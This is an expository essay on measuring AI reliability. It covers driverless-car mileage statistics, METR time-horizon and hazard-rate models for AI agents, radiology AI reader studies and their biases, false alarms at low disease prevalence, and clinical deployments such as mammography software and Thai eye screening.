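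At 4 million miles a week, showing a 20 percent improvement would still take more than 50 years, but a larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. Suppose a fleet has 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and passes a test if no more than two people die in 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average over that distance and would pass by luck only 5 percent of the time. The fleet would cause about 1.3 on average and pass 87 percent of the time. The test would take less than three years. RAND's 500 years therefore depends on both a small fleet and cars that are only slightly better than human drivers.

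### Situations that have not come up yet

Mileage shows how often a car has failed so far, but not how much of what can happen on a road it has already met. What it hasn't met lies mostly in the long tail of rare situations. A formula named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, estimates how much of the tail is still to come:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events seen

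This works because the next event on the road is in almost the same position as one picked at random from a log of past events. The picked event is unlike all the others only if its type occurred just once, so the chance of that is the number of types that occurred only once divided by the total number of events.

Suppose a taxi company has logged 10,000 odd events, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and 400 types of event occurred exactly once. The chance that the next odd event is of a new type is then about 400/10,000, or 4 percent. If the fleet meets 200 odd events a day, about eight of them will be of a type not in the log.

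More driving lowers the chance that the next odd event will be of a new type, but perhaps slowly. Suppose the company has now logged 100,000 odd events, of which 1,500 are the only one of their type. The chance has fallen to 1.5 percent. But if the fleet is now ten times as large and meets 2,000 odd events a day, it will meet about 30 new types a day, more than before.

The cars may handle a new situation without failing. If they handle 95 percent of new types, and the chance that an odd event is a new type is 4 percent, new types will cause failures in 0.2 percent of odd events. The 4 percent estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its events, since finer sorting produces more types that have occurred only once. It applies only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions. When the company opens in another city, an estimate from the old log will understate the chance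 of meeting a new type.

### Errors over a long task

A mistake in office or software work is usually less dangerous than a mistake on the road, but one task can involve hundreds of steps. If every step must succeed, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of doing so, a 100-step task will succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37 percent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
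|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Multiplying the success rates of each step underestimates how often an agent finishes a task if it can correct its mistakes. If an agent slips on 1 percent of steps but catches and repairs nine slips in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes a 100-step task about 90 percent of the time. An agent can therefore become much more reliable by checking its work, even if it slips just as often.

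The philosopher Toby Ord used this kind of compounding to explain measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and timed skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study.

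Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard. A constant hazard produces the same curve as radioactive decay, so the 50 percent horizon is a half-life. If *T* is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

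0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of doing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of doing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on very short tasks. The horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a third of the half-life, at 99 percent about a seventieth, and at 99.9 percent about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a one-hour half-life would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 52 seconds.

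Ord's curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. It also explained why the horizons at 50 and 80 percent were growing at the same rate, since lowering the hazard rate lengthens both by the same factor. But its ratio between the two horizons already looked wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate would make them a third as long.

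Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by adding a second number, *k*, which lets the hazard change during a task. The chance of success becomes

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The fivefold gap that METR had measured corresponds to a *k* of about 0.7. In a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong.

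After the correction, with a *k* of 0.6, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their half-life, but worse on shorter ones. The agent with the one-hour half-life would now be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about three seconds or less.

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents do better the longer they survive. That isn't the only explanation, because METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and don't show when in a task an agent went wrong. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes. Agents would succeed on 73 percent of 15-minute tasks, 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of four-hour tasks. If all tasks instead had the same constant hazard,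 and agents still succeeded on 73 percent of 15-minute tasks, they would succeed on 28 percent of one-hour tasks and less than 1 percent of four-hour tasks. The hazard in the mixture would therefore seem to fall as tasks got longer, even though it was constant within every task.

People's success falls more slowly still, with a *k* of about 0.37. They may be better than models at correcting their own mistakes, or the figure may reflect a mixture of more and less skilled people. Hamilton found no sign that *k* gets closer to the human value as models improve. Newer models have a lower hazard throughout a task, but it declines in much the same way.

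The shape of the curve matters most at high reliability, where there is the least data. Hamilton's curve fits no better overall than the logistic curve that METR still uses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and each was the better fit for seven models. But Ord calculates that the 99 percent horizon on Hamilton's curve is one-twentieth as long as on METR's. It would be hard to settle which curve is right with only 170 tasks. Even if an agent completed all of them at the first attempt, the rule of three would only put its failure rate on such tasks below 1.8 percent, which isn't enough to establish 99 percent reliability. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of about 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

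Not every kind of work has a half-life, and for some work the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left some benchmarks out of its main analysis because success hardly depended on how long the tasks took people. On those benchmarks, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent for most models.

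### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. If each mile driven without a death counts as a success, American drivers reach almost eight nines. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving had taken so long because of a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has achieved only the first nine. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there and still had more to gain.

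If Karpathy is right, a system that goes from nothing to 90 percent in two years would take another eight to reach 99.999 percent, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the last 10 percent to take a few months. As he said, the argument applies only where failures do a lot of harm. He included serious software, because a mistake in it can expose millions of people's personal data.

Constant work per nine is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had gained. The growth in time horizons gives it some support. If the half-life doubles every seven months and the hazard is constant, the failure rate on a task of fixed length falls tenfold about every 23 months, so each nine takes the same time. With a *k* of 0.6, each takes about 39 months. If horizons doubled every four months instead, the figures would be 13 and 22 months. But AI companies have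 spent far more in the later years than in the earlier ones, so equal time per nine doesn't mean equal work.

How much work the next nine takes depends on what causes the remaining failures. Suppose a system fails 10 percent of the time. If nine-tenths of those failures come from one bad sensor, replacing it adds a nine by raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent. If they come from ten equally common faults, engineers must fix nine of them. The remaining 1 percent might then come from 100 rarer faults, all equally common, and the next nine would take 90 repairs. Each rarer fault would also take longer to find. Each nine can therefore take the same amount of work only if engineers get faster at finding and fixing faults as the faults get rarer, or if a single improvement removes many at once.

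Patel suggested that general AI models provide improvements of the second kind. He argued that much of the decade of work on driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language and vision models now have from the start. A model that can infer why someone is waving at traffic doesn't need training on that exact scene. Applying such a model to a new kind of work might then be more like taking a driverless car to a new city than like inventing one. Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than cars, but he doubted that general models had already solved so much of the problem, because language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps. Both could be right, since a general model may reach the first few nines of reliability with little extra work and still have many kinds of rare failure left to fix.

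Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials to prove, even though it isn't ten times harder to achieve. By the rule of three, a system needs about 30 trials without a failure to show one nine (90% reliability), 300 to show two, 3,000 to show three and 30,000 to show four. To prove each nine in the same time as the last, a company has to run trials ten times as fast. Waymo has sped up its driving on roughly that scale, and its cars now drive more in a week than Google's did in the six years to 2015. A hospital that sees five cases of a rare disease a year can't speed up its trials in this way.

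### Ways to need fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with other methods, including simulation, staged scenarios and pilot schemes, rather than making driverless cars wait 500 years. Kalra also warned that overly strict safety standards might permanently prevent widespread deployment, which she called the true test. Waymo puts its cars through a formal safety review, then deploys them without waiting for statistical proof about deaths. The deployed cars accumulate the miles needed for that proof.

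Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event, such as a near miss, thousands of times overnight while varying the speeds, the light and the pedestrian's position. This works well for types of event they know about, but they can't simulate a type that nobody has thought of. A car may also pass the simulated tests because the simulated pedestrians behave more predictably than real ones.

Testing takes fewer miles if it counts something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no one is driving. He read from RAND's graph that about 1 million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's own figure for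 reported crashes is 1.6 million miles. Driverless cars do crash, so comparing them with human drivers takes more miles, but it is feasible. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that did so with roughly 50 million miles.

This method's weakness is that a machine's crashes may differ from a person's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A car that crashed half as often, but killed someone in one of every 58 crashes, would look twice as safe by Bishop's measure while causing 50 percent more deaths. Counting injuries is a reasonable compromise, because they are closer to deaths in severity than dents are and, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, about 70 times as common as deaths.

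Designers can also make failures less harmful. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, but recognises 99 percent of these situations in time and pulls over. Dangerous failures then happen once in a million miles. Engineers need about 300 such situations to check the 99 percent figure. Meeting that many in ordinary driving would take 3 million miles, but engineers can stage them on a test track instead. However, stopping isn't always safe, for example in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't stop at all.

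The last way is to give the hard cases to people. Some medical models give no reading for scans on which their confidence is low. Karpathy expects a similar split in call centres, with AI handling 80 percent of the volume and passing the other 20 percent to people. Suppose a system gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. If it passes on the 200 cases on which its confidence is lowest, and those include 45 of the 50 mistakes, it makes only five mistakes in the 800 it keeps, an error rate of 0.6 percent. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the rate stays at 5 percent however many cases it passes on.

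This can make a system useful years before it is reliable enough to work alone, but it also keeps people in the job. Karpathy suspects that remote staff do more for driverless taxis than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The cases left to people are also likely to be the slow ones. If each of the 200 hard cases takes a person three times as long as an easy one, they account for 43 percent of the original working hours.

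## Tests of AI against radiologists, in the laboratory and at new hospitals

In 2016, Hinton forecast that AI would be much better than radiologists at reading scans within five to ten years. The most direct evidence on this forecast comes from reader studies, in which radiologists and software interpret the same scans and researchers score them all against a reference. Results vary widely. In a study published in September 2026, an AI system did better than 23 of 26 radiologists. In one from a year earlier, radiologists scored 83 percent and the best AI model scored 30 percent.

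### CheXNet

A year after Hinton's remark, a Stanford team reported in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) that its software detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. Andrew Ng, the senior author, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs. The team had taken a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on 98,637 chest X-rays from a public collection. The network and four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, then read 420 other X-rays from the same collection.

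The team compared them by a score called F1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged X-rays that show the disease, with recall (*R*), the share of diseased X-rays that the reader flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387 on average. Neither score is high, since a reader could get 0.435 while missing more than half of the cases and being wrong about more than half of the X-rays they flagged. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly better than CheXNet. The 95 percent confidence interval for CheXNet's lead over the radiologists' average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the true lead may have been tiny.

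It is also unclear what the lead was a lead in, because nobody had confirmed which of the 420 patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against the other four in turn. CheXNet's score was therefore its average agreement with the four radiologists, while a radiologist's score was their average agreement with three colleagues and CheXNet. F1 comes out the same whichever of two readers serves as the reference, so the published figures also reveal how well the radiologists agreed with one another. If *h* is the average agreement between two radiologists,

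(3*h* + 0.435) / 4 = 0.387

which gives *h* ≈ 0.371. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed among themselves. That was impressive for a network in 2017, but it isn't the same as detecting pneumonia better. If five people guess the weight of a cow, the one in the middle will be closest to the others on average, even if all five are far too low. To show that CheXNet was more often right, the team would have needed an outside check, such as laboratory tests or the patients' later course.

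The training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, also had problems. The Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through samples of the collection in 2017 and found that many labels didn't match the images. Some mismatches were unavoidable. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a radiologist who sees a cloudy patch on the lung of a patient with a fever and a cough will call it pneumonia, but may otherwise use a vaguer word, such as "infiltration". The collection had separate labels for the two, and a network can't always predict from the image alone which one the radiologist chose. CheXNet predicted these two labels less accurately than the other 12. The label errors limited what the network could learn, but they didn't directly affect the comparison with radiologists, because the four readers had labelled the 420 X-rays afresh.

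### One model for the abdomen

CheXNet's test against radiologists covered one disease, whereas DAMO RADAR checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. The Chinese technology company Alibaba's research institute and a Zhejiang University hospital published the system in *Science* on 18 September 2026. According to the developers' summary, *RADAR: An Expert-Level Generalist AI for Abdominal CT Diagnosis*, they trained it on more than 400,000 scans and radiologists' reports on them, without further manual labelling.

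*Hinton错了！* ("Hinton was wrong!", 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, describes how the DAMO team's RADAR works. Earlier researchers had tried to match whole scans to whole reports, but an abdominal CT contains hundreds of images, which made a small lesion easy to miss. The DAMO team watched radiologists and saw that they check one organ at a time. RADAR likewise divides the scan into organs and learns to match each organ with the part of the report that describes it. To look for a condition, it compares the organ with two descriptions, one with the condition and one without, and measures which fits better.

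Xinzhiyuan gives these results, in which an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Test | Conditions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 39,160 examinations from the developers' own data | 146 | 0.913 |
| Past scans from eight outside centres | 68 to 136 per centre | About 0.895 |
| 27,267 emergency scans | 17 | 0.904 |
| Two groups of patients with diagnoses confirmed by pathology | 4 cancers | 0.891 to 0.984 |

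The developers have since raised the average to 0.95, according to the Hangzhou newspaper Meiri Shangbao (2026).

In the reader study, 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. The Shanghai news site The Paper (2026) reports that 11 of the radiologists were senior and 15 junior, and that only three, all of them senior, did better than RADAR, and only slightly. This comparison is much broader than CheXNet's, but 300 patients is a small sample for 146 conditions. If each patient had four of the conditions, the average condition would have appeared only about eight times.

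When the same radiologists read scans with RADAR's help, their sensitivity rose by about 10 percent and their reading time fell by 30.7 percent. Xiao Wenbo, the hospital's head of radiology, told Xinzhiyuan that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal CT, so the saving would be six to nine minutes. She wants a doctor to read the scan first and RADAR to check it afterwards, because junior doctors who write reports of near-senior quality with AI return to junior quality without it.

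### Hard cases and overconfidence

General-purpose AI models can also read scans, and patients already send theirs to chatbots. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images collected from radiologists at several institutions. They kept the images private so that no model could have seen them in training. Each reader had to name the single most specific diagnosis and earned one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

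Four qualified radiologists averaged 83 percent and four trainees 45 percent. GPT-5 did best of the five AI models, with 30 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 did worst, with 1 percent. The test had only 50 cases, so these figures are rough, but GPT-5's 95 percent confidence interval, from 20 to 42 percent, was far below the radiologists' average.

The result was out of date within three months. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a November 2025 note from the same group, reported that Google's new model scored 51 percent on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its programming interface. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had considered two other bowel diseases and incorrectly chosen one of them, whereas Gemini identified the swollen appendix and ruled out several conditions that resemble appendicitis.

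Gemini may not have surpassed the trainees, despite the note's title. The original paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of scan as 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays, which can't average to 45 percent. If the breakdown is right, the trainees scored about 56 percent overall, and Gemini only matched them. Either way, the gap between the best model and the qualified radiologists had halved, from 53 points to 26.

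The group's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and, unlike the first, tests whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns ten points if it is correct and loses ten if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000.

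This scoring can separate readers who would rank equally on accuracy. Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right. One answers every case with full confidence and scores 10 × (120 − 80) = 400. The other says "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases that the first reader got wrong, and scores 10 × (120 − 20) = 1,000.

The radiologists scored 988.7, while the best of the 16 models on this measure, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were almost as accurate as the radiologists, with Gemini 3 Pro the most accurate model, so most of the gap in scores came from confident mistakes. According to The Decoder, the researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

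That is not easy to fix, because several leading models made many of their mistakes with high confidence, so their confidence is a poor guide to which cases they should decline. The scoring is also fairly lenient about guessing. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a reader gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the reader should answer only when that chance is above 90 percent. Overconfident models would do even worse if the scoring reflected that harm.

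### Why the results differ

RADAR was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of one kind of work. RadLE tests general-purpose models, which also write letters and computer programs. RADAR also receives the whole CT scan, whereas the first version of RadLE gave each reader a single image.

RadLE also requires harder answers. Its readers must name a disease out of thousands, so guessing scores close to zero, whereas RADAR has to judge whether each condition on a list is present, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

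Datta and colleagues also picked cases that separate experts from novices, and they describe the benchmark as spectrum-biased for that reason. Both radiologists who selected the cases had to have encountered the condition within the previous five years, and the image alone had to be enough for a single clear diagnosis. These requirements probably helped the human readers somewhat, because a disease that radiologists tend to miss on an image is unlikely to be submitted as a case they can solve from the image. RADAR's 39,160 examinations had no such filter, and most abnormalities in routine scans are common ones.

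Before RADAR, the DAMO team built PANDA, which looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans made without contrast dye. Radiologists rarely look for the disease on such scans because it is nearly invisible there. In a review of past scans from 20,530 people, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, according to Xinzhiyuan. On that task, AI is much better than radiologists, as Hinton said.

AI is not better than radiologists across the whole job of reading scans. RADAR, which appeared less than six weeks before Hinton's ten years were up, is the best evidence in his favour, because it replaces the dozens of single-condition tools that a radiologist would otherwise need for the abdomen. But it works only on scans made with contrast dye, and a few senior radiologists still read those scans slightly better than it does. Abdominal scans make up about a quarter of the world's 300 million annual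 CT scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, and radiologists also read X-rays, MRI and ultrasound.

A defender of Hinton could argue that his forecast was only slightly early. Each of DAMO's single-disease models took two or three years to build, and Zhang Jianpeng, one of its researchers, wondered whether the team could finish the list of diseases in a lifetime. A model that learns from existing reports avoids most of that work, and there is no obvious reason the method should work only on abdominal scans. Chest and brain versions might well follow within a few years. Hinton's forecast about capability would then have come true late, provided that the models work as well in ordinary hospitals as in the studies.

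### Shortcuts

A network learns whatever predicts the labels in its training images, and that isn't always the disease. In a 2018 study in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supplied the collection that CheXNet used. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

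About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH's. Knowing where an X-ray came from therefore helped greatly in guessing its label, and Zech's team found that a network could identify the source almost perfectly. One clue was the metal marker that technicians put beside the patient to show left and right, which looks different at different hospitals.

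The team also calculated the AUC from ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the images showed. It was 0.861. About 91 percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If ties count as half, the AUC of such a ranking is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. A researcher who tested only on the original two sources could therefore have mistaken a model that only recognized where an X-ray came from for a fairly good pneumonia detector.

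A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that networks trained to detect COVID-19 could rely on shortcuts. In the data that many groups used early in the pandemic, X-rays of infected patients came from one set of sources and X-rays of everyone else from another. Networks trained on such data were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources, with an AUC of about 0.99, but their AUC fell below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers found that the networks' answers were affected by the lungs, but also by text markers near the edges of the images and the position of the patients' shoulders.

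More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because every added image carries the same clue. Collecting both healthy and diseased cases at each hospital helps more, because the hospital then no longer predicts the label. RADAR's design may also help. Xinzhiyuan quotes Zhang as saying that models that look at the whole abdomen at once take shortcuts very easily. A model that matches the liver with a sentence about the liver gains less from a marker in the corner, but it could still pick up clues that affect the whole image, such as the grain of a particular scanner.

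Distribution shift often exposes a shortcut, since the clue that worked at one hospital stops working at the next. It can also reduce the accuracy of a network that has learned the right features, because a faint tumour that is visible on a sharp scan may not be visible on a blurred one.

### What systems lose at a new hospital

The losses Zech and DeGrave found are larger than most of those in Yu, Mohajer and Eng's review. The RAISE review puts the average loss at 6 percent, which would lower a system's AUC from 0.90 to about 0.85. A system that outperformed most radiologists on data from the hospital where it was developed might be about average after such a loss, but it would still be of some use.

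Some recent systems seem to lose less performance at new hospitals. RADAR's average AUC at the eight outside centres was about 2 percent below its AUC on the developers' own data. Merlin, another model for abdominal CT, learned from more than 6 million CT images along with reports and diagnosis codes, and its developers told AuntMinnie that it maintained its performance on more than 44,000 outside scans. Training on so much data probably exposes a model to more of the variation it will meet elsewhere. However, these results cover individual systems and come from their developers, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than a new review would be. RADAR's 2 percent figure may also be too low, because no outside centre tested all 146 conditions. If the missing ones were harder than average, leaving them out raised the outside score.

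An average loss can also hide a bad result at a particular hospital. If a system loses 2 percent at nine hospitals and 42 percent at a tenth, the average loss is 6 percent. Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that AI models for prostate cancer can match experts in several countries, but that their performance collapses at some hospitals, depending on the quality of the scans.

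A system can have the same AUC at a new hospital and still behave differently, because AUC measures only how well it ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Suppose a system flags every scan that scores above 0.5, and the new hospital's scanner raises every score by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the system now also flags every healthy patient who would have scored between 0.4 and 0.5 at the old hospital. Once somebody notices the shift, they can easily correct it by raising the threshold to 0.6.

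A hospital can notice this only by testing the system on its own patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 138 patients with the disease. If 0.5 percent of the hospital's patients have it, staff must go through nearly 28,000 scans to find that many. A large hospital can do this for a common disease by using old records, but a small one can't do it for most of the conditions on RADAR's list.

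### False alarms when disease is rare

Reader studies usually include a far higher share of patients with disease than a clinic does, because otherwise the radiologists would spend weeks reading healthy scans. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* found that AI did better than radiologists in a comparison using 391 patients, 37 percent of whom had the cancer. Enriching a study with disease needn't change a system's sensitivity or specificity, but it greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct.

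Take a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and use it to screen 100,000 people for a disease that 0.5 percent of them have. It flags 450 of the 500 patients with the disease. It also flags 10 percent of the 99,500 healthy people, or 9,950. Of its 10,400 alarms, about 96 percent are false. The same system would look quite different in a study with as much disease as the pancreatic one:

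| Share of people with the disease | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 percent | 33,300 | 6,300 | 16 percent |
| 5 percent | 4,500 | 9,500 | 68 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 450 | 9,950 | 96 percent |

Raising the system's sensitivity would hardly help, because even if it found all 500 cases, 95 percent of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be true, its specificity would have to rise from 90 to about 99.5 percent.

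Some systems do reach such levels. Meiri Shangbao gives PANDA's sensitivity as 92.9 percent and its specificity as 99.9 percent, and reports that by August 2026 a hospital in Ningbo had used it to find 84 pancreatic cancers in more than 240,000 scans. At that specificity, that many scans would produce about 240 false alarms, or about three for every cancer found. Many doctors would accept three extra examinations per cancer found for a disease that usually kills.

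The problem grows when one system looks for many conditions. If its scores for healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.913 allows a sensitivity and a specificity of about 83 percent each. At that setting, a system that checked for 146 conditions would raise about 25 false alarms per healthy patient on average. A stricter setting, with 99 percent specificity, would cut this to one or two, but the system would then find only about a third of the cases. These figures are rough because RADAR's AUC varies between conditions, but they show that a model can rank patients very well and still make too many errors for its reports to go unchecked.

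A radiologist with 90 percent specificity would raise as many false alarms as the machine. Unlike the machine, though, a radiologist can often dismiss a suspicious finding by checking information beyond the current image.

### What radiologists lose in a reader study

The radiologists who competed with CheXNet knew nothing about the patients' histories, and Rajpurkar and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists did worse on chest X-rays without that information. CheXNet had no histories either, so the contest was fair in one sense. But a clinic deciding whether to replace a radiologist would be comparing software that sees only the image with a doctor who also knows that the patient has had a fever for a week. The Paper makes a similar point about RADAR's reader study, noting that real diagnosis also draws on the patient's complaints, past illnesses and laboratory results.

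CheXNet's test also left out the side view, which up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require. Earlier scans matter too. A spot on the lung that hasn't changed in five years is probably harmless, but an identical spot that wasn't there last year needs attention, and no reader can tell the two apart from one image. Developers can also train models on patient histories and earlier scans, so this handicap isn't permanent. A model that used them well might gain more than radiologists do, because it would have time to read a patient's entire record.

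Radiologists in laboratory studies also know that their answers won't affect patients' care. In a 2008 study in the journal *Radiology*, David Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had originally read in the clinic. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic. When a system narrowly beats radiologists in a laboratory study, the radiologists may therefore be reading less well than they normally do.

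## Trials and everyday use of imaging AI in clinics

By 2016, American radiologists had spent 18 years using software to help them read mammograms, and it had done much worse in clinics than in early studies. Researchers have since tested deep learning in clinics, with better results. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than radiologists without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

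### Computer-aided mammography

The older programs, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decided what to do about each mark. In the first trials, radiologists did better with the programs than without them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998, and Medicare then began paying radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms, according to Mousa.

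The best-known study of the software's results covers about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software in that period. Their biopsy rate then rose 20 percent, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The study came out in 2007, nine years before Hinton's remark.

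Only seven clinics used the software, and the women they screened with it had 156 cancers between them, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, didn't find a benefit either. After centres adopted the software, sensitivity stayed the same, while the share of women they called back for more tests rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Mousa cites a review in which two radiologists reading every mammogram found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks, whereas the software found no more cancers and led to about 10 percent more callbacks. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

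The software failed partly because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. An optimistic estimate is that the software points out one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. If it also puts two to four false marks on each mammogram, the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each of those cancers.

The older programs looked for features their designers had specified by hand after consulting radiologists. *Detecting Breast Cancers with Mammography*, a 2019 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, points out that this biased the programs towards what people already knew to look for. A deep learning network finds its own features in labelled examples, and some may be ones nobody has noticed. Forecasters in 2016 therefore had good reason to expect the new software to detect more than the old, but less reason to expect that doctors would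 use it well or that a good result in an early study would carry over to a clinic.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and then waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to look at the pictures. Google's deep learning system could detect the disease with more than 90 percent accuracy and give an answer in under ten minutes.

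*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 Thai clinics tried the system. Its designers had set it to reject poor-quality photographs to keep it accurate. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. The system also ran on remote servers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

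An imperfect system is safer if it rejects doubtful cases, but someone has to deal with the rejections. In Thailand, this initially fell to the patients, some of whom had to take another day off work. The team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected pictures alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients unnecessary trips but took up more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

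Google's system was accurate on the pictures it accepted, although it frustrated the nurses who had to use it. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while the retina specialists who checked every picture as a precaution caught 84.8 percent. Specificity was about 95 percent for both.

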